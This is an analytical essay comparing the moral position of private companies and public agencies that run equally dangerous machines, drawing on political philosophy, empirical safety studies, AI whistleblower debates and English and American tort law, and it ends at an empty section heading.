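Cordelli's best reply is that many contracts together weaken a government's control over its contractors. As a government contracts out more of its work, it loses skilled staff to private firms, along with the knowledge it needs to judge its contractors. It also comes to depend on firms that can threaten to move their money elsewhere. If the company supplies half the country's electricity and employs everyone who understands the machine, the legislature may be afraid to use its right to switch the machine off.

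*Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel, 2015) argues that privatisation weakens citizens' sense of shared responsibility. But this depends on the circumstances. Volokh imagines private prisons so controversial that citizens and politicians watch them more closely than public ones. A licence therefore gives a company authority, at least towards the country's own citizens, if the legislature really controls what the company does.

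The charity is in a worse position than the licensed company. Even if its founder gives the electricity away and loves the poor, she has decided by herself that everyone will face the danger. She resembles Cordelli's donor, except that she endangers people as well as helping them. Dorfman and Harel apply their argument to non-profits as well as companies. If anyone commits the further wrong in the conclusion, she does, although she makes no money.

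A dictator's agency belongs to the state, but Dorfman and Harel would not call it public if its officials served only themselves. Volokh notes the odd result that replacing a well-controlled private company with a corrupt state agency might then count as privatisation. A harder case is a benevolent dictator who correctly judges that his people want the machine. Dorfman and Harel do not think that representation always requires elections, so they might accept his decision. Cordelli would reject it even if the people had voted to make him dictator, because they cannot authorise a ruler who leaves them no active part in shaping the laws.

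Secrecy makes a democracy's authority harder to establish. An elected leader and a few officials might approve the machine, pay for it from a hidden budget, and tell nobody else. American officials likewise kept the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, secret from the public. Even if officials sincerely try to do what the voters would want, voters cannot object to a project they have never heard of, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for it.

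A legislature could authorise secret projects by openly allowing a class of them, such as new weapons, and appointing a committee to oversee them. But a general permission to keep military secrets is not obviously permission to risk everyone's life. A company that ran its machine openly, under a licence that newspapers had debated for years, would have a better claim to act for the citizens than a secret programme with only that general permission.

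### Which public a public purpose serves

The last column of the table is the same in every row. Even an open and thoroughly democratic agency acts in the name of only its own citizens, who are one per cent of the people exposed. For everyone else, such as a fisherman in Peru, the agency's purpose is as private as the company's.

Dorfman and Harel's "we" refers to the members of a political community, and Cordelli's shared will is the will of a country's citizens. Their arguments may show that a country's own citizens have a further complaint against an unlicensed company, but they do not show that foreigners have a stronger complaint against the company than against the agency. Other government decisions that affect foreigners, such as setting interest rates, do not usually put every foreigner's life at stake, so they offer limited support to a defender of the agency.

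A treaty would come closer to what the first premise requires. If most of the world's governments approved the machine after public debate, and their inspectors could shut it down, many more of the people exposed to the risk would have some say. Others would still have none, since some governments do not represent their own people and future generations cannot vote. The governments could also choose a private operator, and a company working under such a treaty would have more authority over the people it endangers than a national agency acting alone.

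Another possibility is to adapt Cordelli's proposal for public agencies. According to Volokh, she would have officials share control of an agency with members of the public, who would be chosen by lot from the people its rules affect and could veto some of its regulations. If we drew 100 people by lot from everyone exposed to the machine, we should expect 99 of them to be foreigners. It is hard to imagine a government giving such a group a veto over its power supply, and how reluctant it would be gives some indication of how little say foreigners have now.

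No existing body can decide in everyone's name, so the first premise, taken literally, forbids every risk to everyone, which is too strict. Suppose an asteroid will destroy the Earth next week, and one company has a rocket that could deflect it. Launching the rocket has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a different catastrophe. The company should launch it, even though there is no time for a vote.

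A more plausible premise is that anyone who imposes such a risk must give the people exposed to it as much say as the circumstances allow. The company with the rocket meets this requirement, because everyone would die if it asked first. Neither operator of the electricity machine has that excuse, since both could have spent years consulting people abroad. The agency may have consulted its own citizens, which gives it an advantage over an unlicensed company but not over one with an equally democratic licence.

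### Wrongs that come with public power

Even a well-authorised agency may wrong people in a way that a company usually cannot, by making them pay for the machine. People who hate a company's machine can refuse to buy its electricity, although this will not make them safer, but they must pay the taxes that support an agency's machine or face punishment. Being forced to finance a danger to one's own children seems worse than merely being exposed to it.

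In many countries, a government has some immunity from lawsuits, and it can write the rules under which its victims sue. A company may get similar protection, but it has to persuade a legislature to grant it. A government can also classify a safety report and imprison the engineer who publishes it. A company can fire the engineer and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but it needs the state's help to make telling the public a crime.

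These powers matter because of domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss cleaners whose contractors sent them, without warning, into offices used by people with Covid-19. The cleaners' situation was worse because the people with the power to endanger them were also responsible for protecting them. A state is in this position towards all its citizens. They rely on it to protect them from dangerous companies, and they may have nobody to protect them from its own machine. An agency that inspects itself could therefore leave them more exposed to unchecked power than a company under vigilant inspection would.

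Public officials also usually act within a relationship of trust, so they can betray people in a way that a stranger cannot. This was the difference between the official who approved the machine for a bribe and the founder who wanted to get rich. Some courts award extra damages when officials abuse their power, which fits the idea that public status can make a wrong worse.

The argument from authority even gives a reason to think so. If an agency acts in its citizens' name, it also does wrong in their name. Dorfman and Harel accept that citizens have an additional reason to protest against injustice by officials, because that injustice is attributable to the citizens. Volokh doubts that this additional reason matters much, since citizens already have sufficient reason to oppose any serious injustice. But the attribution may also affect how badly the citizens are wronged. An agency that runs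 a machine without justification endangers its citizens and also makes them partly answerable for endangering everybody else.

Bureaucracies may also lack much of the authority that supposedly distinguishes them from companies. Cordelli wants the public to share control of agencies because she worries about officials who use their discretion to impose their own judgment. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of her book, argues that policymaking by bureaucrats faces legitimacy challenges similar to those she raises against privatisation.

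Suppose both operators discover that their machines are ten times as dangerous as they announced, and both keep quiet. The company has deceived its customers and its regulator, while the agency has deceived the citizens it acts for, who paid for the machine and trusted the agency to tell them about the danger. If the company had a proper licence, those citizens seem to have a stronger complaint against the agency, although the danger is the same and nobody at the agency has made money.

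## Whether profit-seeking makes the risk larger

The two machines in the example are equally dangerous by stipulation, but real companies and agencies may differ in how carefully they run dangerous operations. If the hope of profit leads operators to take larger risks, people have good reason to fear a company's machine more than an agency's, even if profit makes no moral difference between equally safe machines.

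Profit might cause danger, as when an owner leaves out a safeguard to save money. Or it might only be correlated with danger, if companies tended to enter riskier lines of work than government agencies do. Either relationship could help a legislature decide whose machine to allow, but removing the profit would make the machine safer only if profit causes the danger.

### Why an owner might skimp on safety

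If avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10 to each person, the safeguard that would cut the machine's one-in-a-million risk by a tenth is worth $1 to each person on Earth, or $8 billion in all. The company's 10 million owners would pay for it out of their profits, but the extra safety is worth only $10 million to them. If they think only of themselves, they will refuse the safeguard if it costs more than that.

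Normally the law can correct this by making companies pay for the harm they do. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If this one has assets of $50 billion and the safeguard lowers the chance of losing them by one in ten million, the safeguard is worth $5,000 to the owners. The law may also limit what an operator has to set aside. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that American law required commercial nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million in liability cover. An operator has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it would have to pay.

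Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that spends an extra year on testing may lose its customers to a rival that does not. Even a well-meaning founder may therefore have to hurry to stay in business. Rivals could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent this. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt in the US Senate to create an exemption for AI, which might allow such agreements, depending on its terms.

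Profit also gives owners a reason to be careful. An owner who expects to make $20 billion selling electricity from a machine could lose that income if it breaks or a regulator shuts it down. Whether this outweighs the temptation to skimp on safety depends on the case.

### Why a state might be no more careful

A government that counted only the safety of its own 340 million citizens would value the same safeguard at $340 million, which is 34 times its value to the company's owners but less than a twentieth of its value to humanity. The government would therefore install the safeguard if it cost $100 million, though the company would not, and neither would install it if it cost $1 billion.

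This assumes that the government acts on its citizens' interest in safety, and it may not. A government that fears that an enemy will get a weapon first has the same reason to hurry as a company that fears a competitor. An official who has promised to open a power station by a national holiday may overrule the engineers who want another month.

Regulators may also be more lenient with public bodies. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that a public agency often finds it harder than a company to obey safety rules and has less to lose by breaking them. A company can pass the cost of a filter on to its customers if its competitors need filters too, while the manager of a public plant has to persuade politicians to provide the money. Fining the agency hurts the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can hardly close down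 a body such as the US Navy.

Agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity supplier, resisted environmental laws that obstructed its Tellico Dam. After losing a series of administrative and court battles, it obtained an exemption through legislation. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had suggested in 1977 that large public enterprises and widespread public regulation may be incompatible. A company can also lobby for an exemption, but Konisky and Teodoro expect it to succeed less often.

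### Reactors before and after their sale

Nuclear power offers a test of what happens when an operator's profits depend more on its performance. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so an idle reactor did not necessarily cost a utility much. The new owners sold power at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety.

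Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups of reactors using difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the reactors that were sold, and from ten to eight at the others. The fall of two at the others presumably reflects nationwide trends, so the estimated effect of the sale is the remaining fall of two. Hausman counted fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. She also examined workers' radiation exposure.

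Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved after the reactors were sold. This is more surprising because Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, which could have created more opportunities for accidents. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners had improved management and maintenance because a safety incident could lead to a long and expensive shutdown.

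The size of the improvement is uncertain. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated Hausman's analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller and less significant effect, which became insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in a published comment. Unsafe events are rare, so an insignificant result could be consistent with a modest effect in either direction. But even Lei and Tsai's results do not suggest that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

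Fewer emergency shutdowns also don't necessarily mean a reactor is safer. A careful operator may shut a reactor down when something looks wrong, while one eager to keep selling power may wait. Hausman's evidence is stronger because it also includes fires and enforcement actions, which an operator cannot reduce just by keeping the reactor on.

The comparison is better evidence about the incentive to make money than about public ownership, because a price-regulated utility can have shareholders too. It also comes from one country, and selling a reactor in a country with weaker regulation might have different results. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) describes large and persistent differences between countries in how reliably reactors run, with American reactors well ahead of those in other highly developed economies.

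### Violations at public and private facilities

Konisky and Teodoro compared public with private ownership using American records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Both laws apply to public agencies and companies that do much the same work. Their regressions controlled for facility size, state, year, and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment.

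| Violation | Average across all facilities | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | Just over 11% of plants and hospitals | 9% more likely |
| High-priority clean-air violation | Just over 5% of plants and hospitals | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe drinking water or missing treatment | 0.15 violations per utility per year | 14% more violations |
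| Failure to test or report water quality | 0.69 violations per utility per year | 29% more violations |

For both clean-air measures, the difference was about one percentage point, so the percentages make the gap look larger than it is. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the clean-air rules were also about 20 per cent less likely to receive a financial penalty than private ones. The gaps for other kinds of sanction were small and not statistically significant.

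Some of the difference in violations may not be the managers' fault. A public utility may have to serve places that companies avoid, and a dirty river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility. Testing and reporting depend more on management, and the gap was widest for those violations. However, when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that had to report under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private ownership was no longer statistically significant. These results suggest that public ownership does not make an operator more law-abiding, and in some industries seems to make it slightly less so.

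It also does not follow that governments should sell their power stations. Indiana University's account of the research, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), lists stronger incentives and more help for public agencies to comply among the alternatives.

The findings of both the reactor study and the pollution study depend on a regulator who can hurt a company financially, so they give us no reason to trust a company that nobody inspects. Hausman thinks the improvement she found might disappear if safety rules became less strict, or if a plant was about to close and had no future profits to protect. The quality of enforcement matters too. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the American regulator tends to send less experienced inspectors to reactors far from its regional offices, and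 that doubling inspectors' experience raised staff scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) traced the outbreak to a military microbiology facility in the city.

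Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated the hospital records, so they used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. They worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the facility. Livestock died in six villages further along the line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Several victims had attended military classes near the facility that began on Monday 2 April. From that day until the first recorded illnesses, the wind blew along the line only on the Monday.

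Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, writes that the facility was developing biological weapons in violation of an international agreement. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened after the leak, and they might have saved more people if they had known. Meanwhile, officials put up posters warning people about uninspected meat and burned it at checkpoints. The National Security Archive recounts that American intelligence analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals and found signs of an accident, including decontamination trucks around the compound.

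Nobody at the facility stood to make a profit. The leak shows that an operator can endanger a city and conceal the danger for reasons unrelated to money, though one case is not enough to judge whether states are generally more careless than companies. A company might have wanted to hide such a leak just as much, but it could not have sent the secret police to collect the hospital records.

### From ordinary accidents to catastrophes

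Power plants break pollution rules often enough for researchers to count the violations, but researchers cannot count catastrophes caused by a machine that might kill everyone, because no one would be left to count them. A clean record would also barely help us tell a safer design from a more dangerous one. Suppose a thousand machines ran for their whole working lives. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, the chance that none would do so is 99.9 per cent. If each were ten times as dangerous, it would still be 99 per cent.

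Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller failures. Hausman assumes that the incidents she counted are correlated with the risk of disaster, which she could not measure. This is reasonable where the same bad maintenance causes both, but an owner has different incentives to prevent each. An owner will replace a worn pump that stops the machine for a week every year, because each stoppage loses money. A safeguard against killing everyone would never increase sales, and the owner's financial loss from the catastrophe could not exceed the company's assets. A profit-seeking operator might therefore be excellent at preventing frequent small failures and still neglect the rare enormous one.

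Evidence about public agencies is just as hard to extend to catastrophic risks. A water utility that forgets to send in its samples is a poor guide to how a government would run a machine that could end the world. Officials might take much more care with the machine, or military secrecy might keep out the kind of inspectors who catch the utility.

### What AI employees said about their companies

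In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), which listed dangers from AI up to and including human extinction. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and doubted that special forms of corporate governance could overcome these incentives. According to the letter, the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to tell governments. Employees could have warned the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of the risks came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

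The letter asked companies to support open criticism, not to punish criticism about risk, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them to tolerate employees publishing confidential information about risks if other channels failed. Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI.

This is testimony from insiders about an incentive, and it does not measure how much danger the incentive creates. The signatories also did not compare companies with government laboratories, where staff may face prison for revealing secrets. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, did criticize the companies' conduct. According to Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight*, he told the Washington Post that they had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach,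 and that this was the opposite of what such a powerful and poorly understood technology needs.

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down under pressure from press coverage and that the law would have given him little protection. They also describe a dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns, and she denies the misconduct it alleged. Outsiders can rarely establish the truth in such cases.

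Lawmakers have since acted on some of the letter's demands. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage risks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers too, though Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

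Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects only warnings about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A warning that a system might kill everyone would meet that threshold, but an engineer who reports a fault might not be protected if they can't show that it could cause that much harm. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect warnings of any "substantial and specific" danger to the public. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

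### Whose risks companies describe

The letter expressed concern about what companies keep to themselves, while *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) examines what they publish. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, must describe their "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They have to disclose a harm to strangers only if it may also hurt the company.

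The researchers collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI systems caused harm, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident.

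Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. For example, Alphabet, Google's owner, had already warned investors of the relevant type of risk when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type.

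Disclosure has improved in other areas. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share was 99 per cent before 2024 and has been 96 per cent since. The researchers suggest that companies give more attention to harms for which someone can make them pay, and that fines from public authorities could have the same effect.

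This fits the idea that a company overlooks losses that fall on others, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Companies write these filings for investors, so they may leave out harms to other people simply because the law doesn't require them to disclose those harms. The researchers observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them or how carefully they ran their systems. They did not compare companies with public agencies, and they could not include private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

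An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also differ from the harms that companies ignore, because shareholders would die too. Losing readers in Turkey, by contrast, costs Alphabet's shareholders very little. Investors therefore have some reason to care about extinction, but like the machine's owners, they bear only a tiny share of the total danger.

### Why the sign drops out

Even if much better evidence showed that companies usually run more dangerous machines than agencies do, it would not follow that a company wrongs people more than an agency does by running an equally dangerous machine.

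Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe and *W* the strength of an exposed person's complaint. If profit affects *W* only by raising *p*, then for any fixed *p*, *W* is the same with or without the profit. Treating profit as a separate aggravating factor would count the same danger twice.

Suppose there are two van drivers, one of whom gets a bonus for arriving early. If you have to cross the road in front of one of them and can't see how fast either is going, you should choose the driver without the bonus. But if you can see that both are driving at 30 miles an hour with equal care, you have no further complaint against the driver with the bonus. If the driver without the bonus is doing 50 and the other is doing 30, you have a stronger complaint against the one doing 50, even if drivers with bonuses are more dangerous on average.

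Showing that profit causes danger, rather than merely accompanying it, would not help the case for treating profit as an aggravating factor. If a bonus makes a driver speed up from 30 to 50, the bonus explains why you are in greater danger, but your complaint is about the speed. An employer can wrong pedestrians by offering such bonuses, and a founder can wrong people by promising investors returns that she can deliver only by skipping tests. These acts are wrong because they increase the danger, and an official who promises a minister the impossible commits the same kind of wrong.

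In practice, we seldom know *p*. The one-in-a-million figure for a real machine would probably come from the operator's own engineers, and the profit motive is a reason to doubt it. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the company has underestimated the risk a hundredfold, and only a 1 per cent chance that the agency has. Our estimate should then be about 10.9 in a million for the company's machine and about 2 in a million for the agency's, although both operators announce the same figure. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand more proof from the company.

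After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, someone might reverse those percentages for an agency that works in secret. Either way, independent inspectors could settle much of the doubt about how dangerous each machine is. If they confirmed that both machines had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the company's profits would no longer be evidence of greater danger to the people exposed. Anyone who still believed that the company wronged those people more than the agency did would need a reason unrelated to safety.

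## How courts, jurors and ordinary people treat profit from risk

Judges in England and Wales impose a larger fine when an organisation has killed someone by saving money on safety. If they do this because saving money makes the death a worse wrong, they have a reason to condemn profit that does not depend on how dangerous companies are. But judges also use fines to deter others and to take back what an offender gained, and a larger fine for either purpose does not imply that the victim has a stronger complaint.

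### Fines for corporate manslaughter

An organisation commits corporate manslaughter if someone dies because its senior managers ran it in a grossly negligent way. Both companies and public bodies can commit the offence, so the sentencing rules allow a fairly close comparison between them. Judges follow the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline, which sets fines from £180,000 to £20 million. They consider how foreseeable the injury was, how far the organisation fell short of proper standards, how widespread the failure was and how many people it killed or endangered. For the more serious offences, the starting point is £7.5 million if the organisation's turnover is above £50 million. A local authority's annual budget counts as its turnover.

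The judge then increases the fine for "cost-cutting at the expense of safety", for hiding the illegal activity and for exploiting vulnerable victims. The judge should normally also add any measurable sum that the organisation gained or saved through the offence. But if a public body or charity shows that the fine would significantly damage its services, the judge should normally reduce the fine substantially.

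Suppose a haulage company and a town council each have £60 million a year, each saves £1 million by not replacing the worn brakes on its lorries, and each has a lorry that kills a pedestrian as a result. Both judges start at £7.5 million, raise the fine to £9 million for cost-cutting, and add the £1 million saved, which makes £10 million. The council then shows that paying this would force it to close care homes, so its judge reduces the fine to £4 million, which is £6 million less than the company pays.

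That does not mean the company wronged its victim more. The council's judge reduced the fine to protect the people in the care homes, who had nothing to do with the brakes, and would have done the same for a charity. The company's judge may consider the fine's effect on staff, customers and the local economy, but not on shareholders or directors.

The increase for cost-cutting does look like a judgement about blame, since it appears in the same list as concealment and the exploitation of vulnerable people. But it applies to anyone who trades safety for money, whatever the money is for. It would cover a charity that leaves worn brakes on its vans to spend more on famine relief, but not a very profitable company that spends generously on safety and kills someone through some other gross failure. The judge may still increase the company's fine because of its high profit margin, since the fine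 has to be large enough for managers and shareholders to feel it. That doesn't imply the company is more to blame, just as a rich driver's parking isn't worse than a poor driver's, even if it might take a larger fine to deter the rich driver.

### Why English courts punish officials and profiteers

In a civil case, a court normally orders the wrongdoer to compensate the victim. English courts can sometimes add exemplary damages to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. In *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restricted these awards to a few situations.

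Rookes, a draughtsman at Britain's state airline, BOAC, resigned from his union. Other members threatened to strike unless the airline removed him, and it dismissed him. He sued the men responsible, and the trial judge told the jury it could award exemplary damages for deliberate illegality. Lord Devlin thought this far too broad. Unless a statute provides otherwise, he limited exemplary damages to oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional acts by government servants, and to conduct that the defendant has calculated will earn him a profit that may well exceed the compensation he must pay.

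The rule about government servants goes back to 1763, when the authorities raided the North Briton newspaper. They held a printer for about six hours and gave him beefsteaks and beer. The Chief Justice thought £20 might have covered the injury, but the jury awarded £300 and the court let the award stand. Lord Devlin wanted to keep these larger awards against officials because they restrain the abuse of executive power. He refused to extend them to powerful companies, which must pay ordinary damages for their illegal acts but should not be punished merely for being powerful. He treated officials differently because they are also servants of the people and must always subordinate their power to that duty.

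Lord Devlin wanted to punish calculated profit because compensation may be less than the wrongdoer gains. A publisher who expects to make £5 million from a libel and pay £2 million in compensation will still gain £3 million. Without a further penalty, anyone rich enough could violate other people's rights and treat the compensation as a business expense. Exemplary damages are meant to "teach a wrongdoer that tort does not pay" (a tort is a civil wrong such as libel or trespass). His reasoning extends beyond making money to taking property because the owner won't sell it or wants more than the taker is willing to pay.

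The English rules on exemplary damages do not generally favour public bodies. An official who abuses power may have to pay these damages even without gaining anything, while a company that does the same thing may not have to unless it was calculating a profit. English courts may treat profit as making some wrongs more serious, but they treat public power the same way.

Lord Devlin also distinguished exemplary damages from aggravated damages, which compensate a victim for the additional injury that a defendant's malice, spite or arrogance does to their dignity. These motives increase what the court thinks the victim has suffered, but Lord Devlin did not include the desire for gain among them. He doubted that Rookes could claim even aggravated damages, because the union men wronged him mainly to get what they wanted and not to hurt him. Exemplary damages for a profitable wrong go to the victim,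 but their purpose is to punish the defendant, and Lord Devlin worried about giving windfalls to people whom the punishable conduct had not affected.

Some operators may be covered by neither rule. In *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary* (House of Lords, 2001), Lord Slynn recalled a claim by customers of South West Water, a supplier set up by statute. They alleged that its staff had behaved arrogantly and deliberately misled them. The Court of Appeal held in 1993 that the staff were not exercising government power and that the claim fit neither rule. A licensed company that hid the electricity machine's dangers out of embarrassment might escape exemplary damages in the same way.

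A catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate, so any profit from the electricity machine would exceed the compensation. This is an extreme case of the calculation that Lord Devlin wanted to punish. But nobody would be left to sue for exemplary damages either, so the threat of punishment has to apply before the catastrophe, for example through fines for leaving out a safeguard.

### Liability without fault

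American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which means that a person must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second), a summary of the law that courts often follow, justified this rule on the ground that someone who creates an abnormal risk "for his own purposes" should compensate the neighbours it harms.

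That phrase seems to support treating a company more harshly than an agency, and so does the exception in section 521, although the exception depends on public duty rather than the absence of profit. According to Tort Law's *Section 16.27 Public Duty* (2016), strict liability does not apply to abnormally dangerous activities that a public officer, public employee or common carrier performs under a public duty. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway, that must accept goods from the public, and it may be privately owned and run for profit. A railway that has to carry a customer's explosives has not chosen to endanger the towns along the line. An official whom the legislature orders to run the machine could use the same defence, but a company that merely has a licence to run it could not, because it is free to refuse. Victims can still sue for negligence when the exception applies.

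Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) also listed several factors for deciding whether an activity was abnormally dangerous, including its "value to the community", which counted against strict liability. A court might have decided that cheap electricity was valuable enough to excuse both operators from paying, since its value does not depend on who owns the machine. The Restatement (Third) removed this factor. Its only criteria are that the activity is uncommon and remains significantly risky when everyone takes reasonable care, so both machines would qualify.

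Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, finds several justifications for the new rules, including nonreciprocal benefit, the idea that strict liability is more appealing when an activity endangers outsiders and benefits only a few. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and mauls a neighbour, the zoo is strictly liable, but a visitor mauled at the zoo has to prove negligence, because visitors go there for their own benefit. By the same reasoning, the machine's customers might have a weaker claim to strict liability than a fisherman in Peru who gets nothing from it.

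Simons argues that the test can consistently consider who benefits from an activity while excluding the activity's value, because that value is separate from how widely people share the benefits. The machine's electricity could be worth $200 billion and still go to a small part of humanity. But it is hard to say how widely a benefit spreads. Blasting profits the company that does it but may also make buildings cheaper for everyone. Simons also notes that Mike Tyson might get as much companionship from a pet tiger as other people get from their dogs.

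Cases of necessity provide the clearest legal contrast between private and public benefit. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the crew of a ship kept it tied to a dock during a storm, and it damaged the dock. Their decision was reasonable, but the shipowner had to pay because they had saved his property at the dock owner's expense. Under the traditional American rule, someone who destroys a house to stop a fire from spreading through a city owes the owner nothing. Private gain affects only who pays in these cases. The shipowner's gain could not have made a wrong worse, because the crew did nothing wrong.

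In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co.* (1967), a California appeal court held Lockheed strictly liable after vibrations from a rocket motor test damaged a neighbour's water well. It did so partly because a company "engaged in the enterprise for profit" was best placed to pass the cost on to the public. This is a reason to make a business pay whether or not it deserves blame. It might apply even more strongly to a government agency, which can spread the cost among all taxpayers.

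French jurists developed a more direct link between profit and liability in the 1890s, when factory machines were injuring workers who often could not prove that anybody was at fault. Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand argued that liability should depend on risk instead of fault. Under the theory of *risque-profit*, whoever profits from a dangerous activity must pay for the damage it causes, applying the principle that whoever enjoys a benefit should carry the burden. A rival theory, *risque créé*, makes people pay for damage from the dangers they create whether or not they profit.

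French law has made the state pay even when it was not at fault and made no profit. In 1895 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, awarded a pension to a worker named Cames, whose hand was injured by a piece of metal at a state arsenal. In *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919), it made the state pay for damage caused when grenades stored in a fort near Paris exploded during the First World War. It held that keeping so many explosives near homes exposed the neighbours to more danger than they should have to bear. If profit were the only basis for liability without fault, these victims would have had a weaker claim, because the munitions served national defence.

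### What happens when jurors see a company

Jury verdicts are a better guide than statutes to what ordinary people think. MacCoun's *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* reports that a study of 20 years of verdicts in Cook County, Illinois, found larger awards against companies and governments than against individuals in comparable cases. Many people assume that jurors simply take money from whoever can afford to pay.

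MacCoun tested whether jurors treat defendants differently because they are wealthy or are companies. In the study, 256 people on jury duty in California read six injury cases in which the defendant was a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a company with the same assets as the wealthy individual. They rated liability from 1 (completely confident that the defendant was not liable) to 14 (completely confident that the defendant was liable). The average was 8.90 for the poor individual, 8.99 for the wealthy individual and 9.59 for the company. Wealth had no detectable effect on the ratings, but being a company raised them slightly.

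MacCoun's second experiment, with 209 jurors, comes closer to testing the profit motive. In its scenario, a worker becomes ill after landscaping property that the defendant is developing for either business or personal use. The table shows the average award, counting jurors who found no liability as awarding nothing.

| Defendant | Developing the land for personal use | Developing the land for business |
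|---|---|---|
| Poor individual | $80,353 | $98,188 |
| Wealthy individual | $85,000 | $124,306 |
| Company | $142,052 | $114,433 |

A business purpose raised the average award against the wealthy individual by 46 per cent, although the illness and the defendant's assets were the same. MacCoun suggests that jurors may treat commercial activity as an aggravating circumstance when they set the amount. This is some of the best evidence that people see profit that way, but it is not strong. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the purpose did not reliably affect awards against the company or the liability of any defendant. The cases also differed in more than profit, because a landowner who develops a property for his own use would probably be exposed to the same toxic substances as the worker, while a business development may expose more people.

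The larger awards against governments in Cook County also cannot be a response to profit. MacCoun considers the possibility that people find it easier to punish an impersonal organisation, or expect more care from one. He describes a study by Valerie Hans in which verdicts against non-profit companies fell between those against individuals and those against ordinary companies. This suggests that distrust of profit explains only part of the difference.

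### Punishing a company for counting the cost of lives

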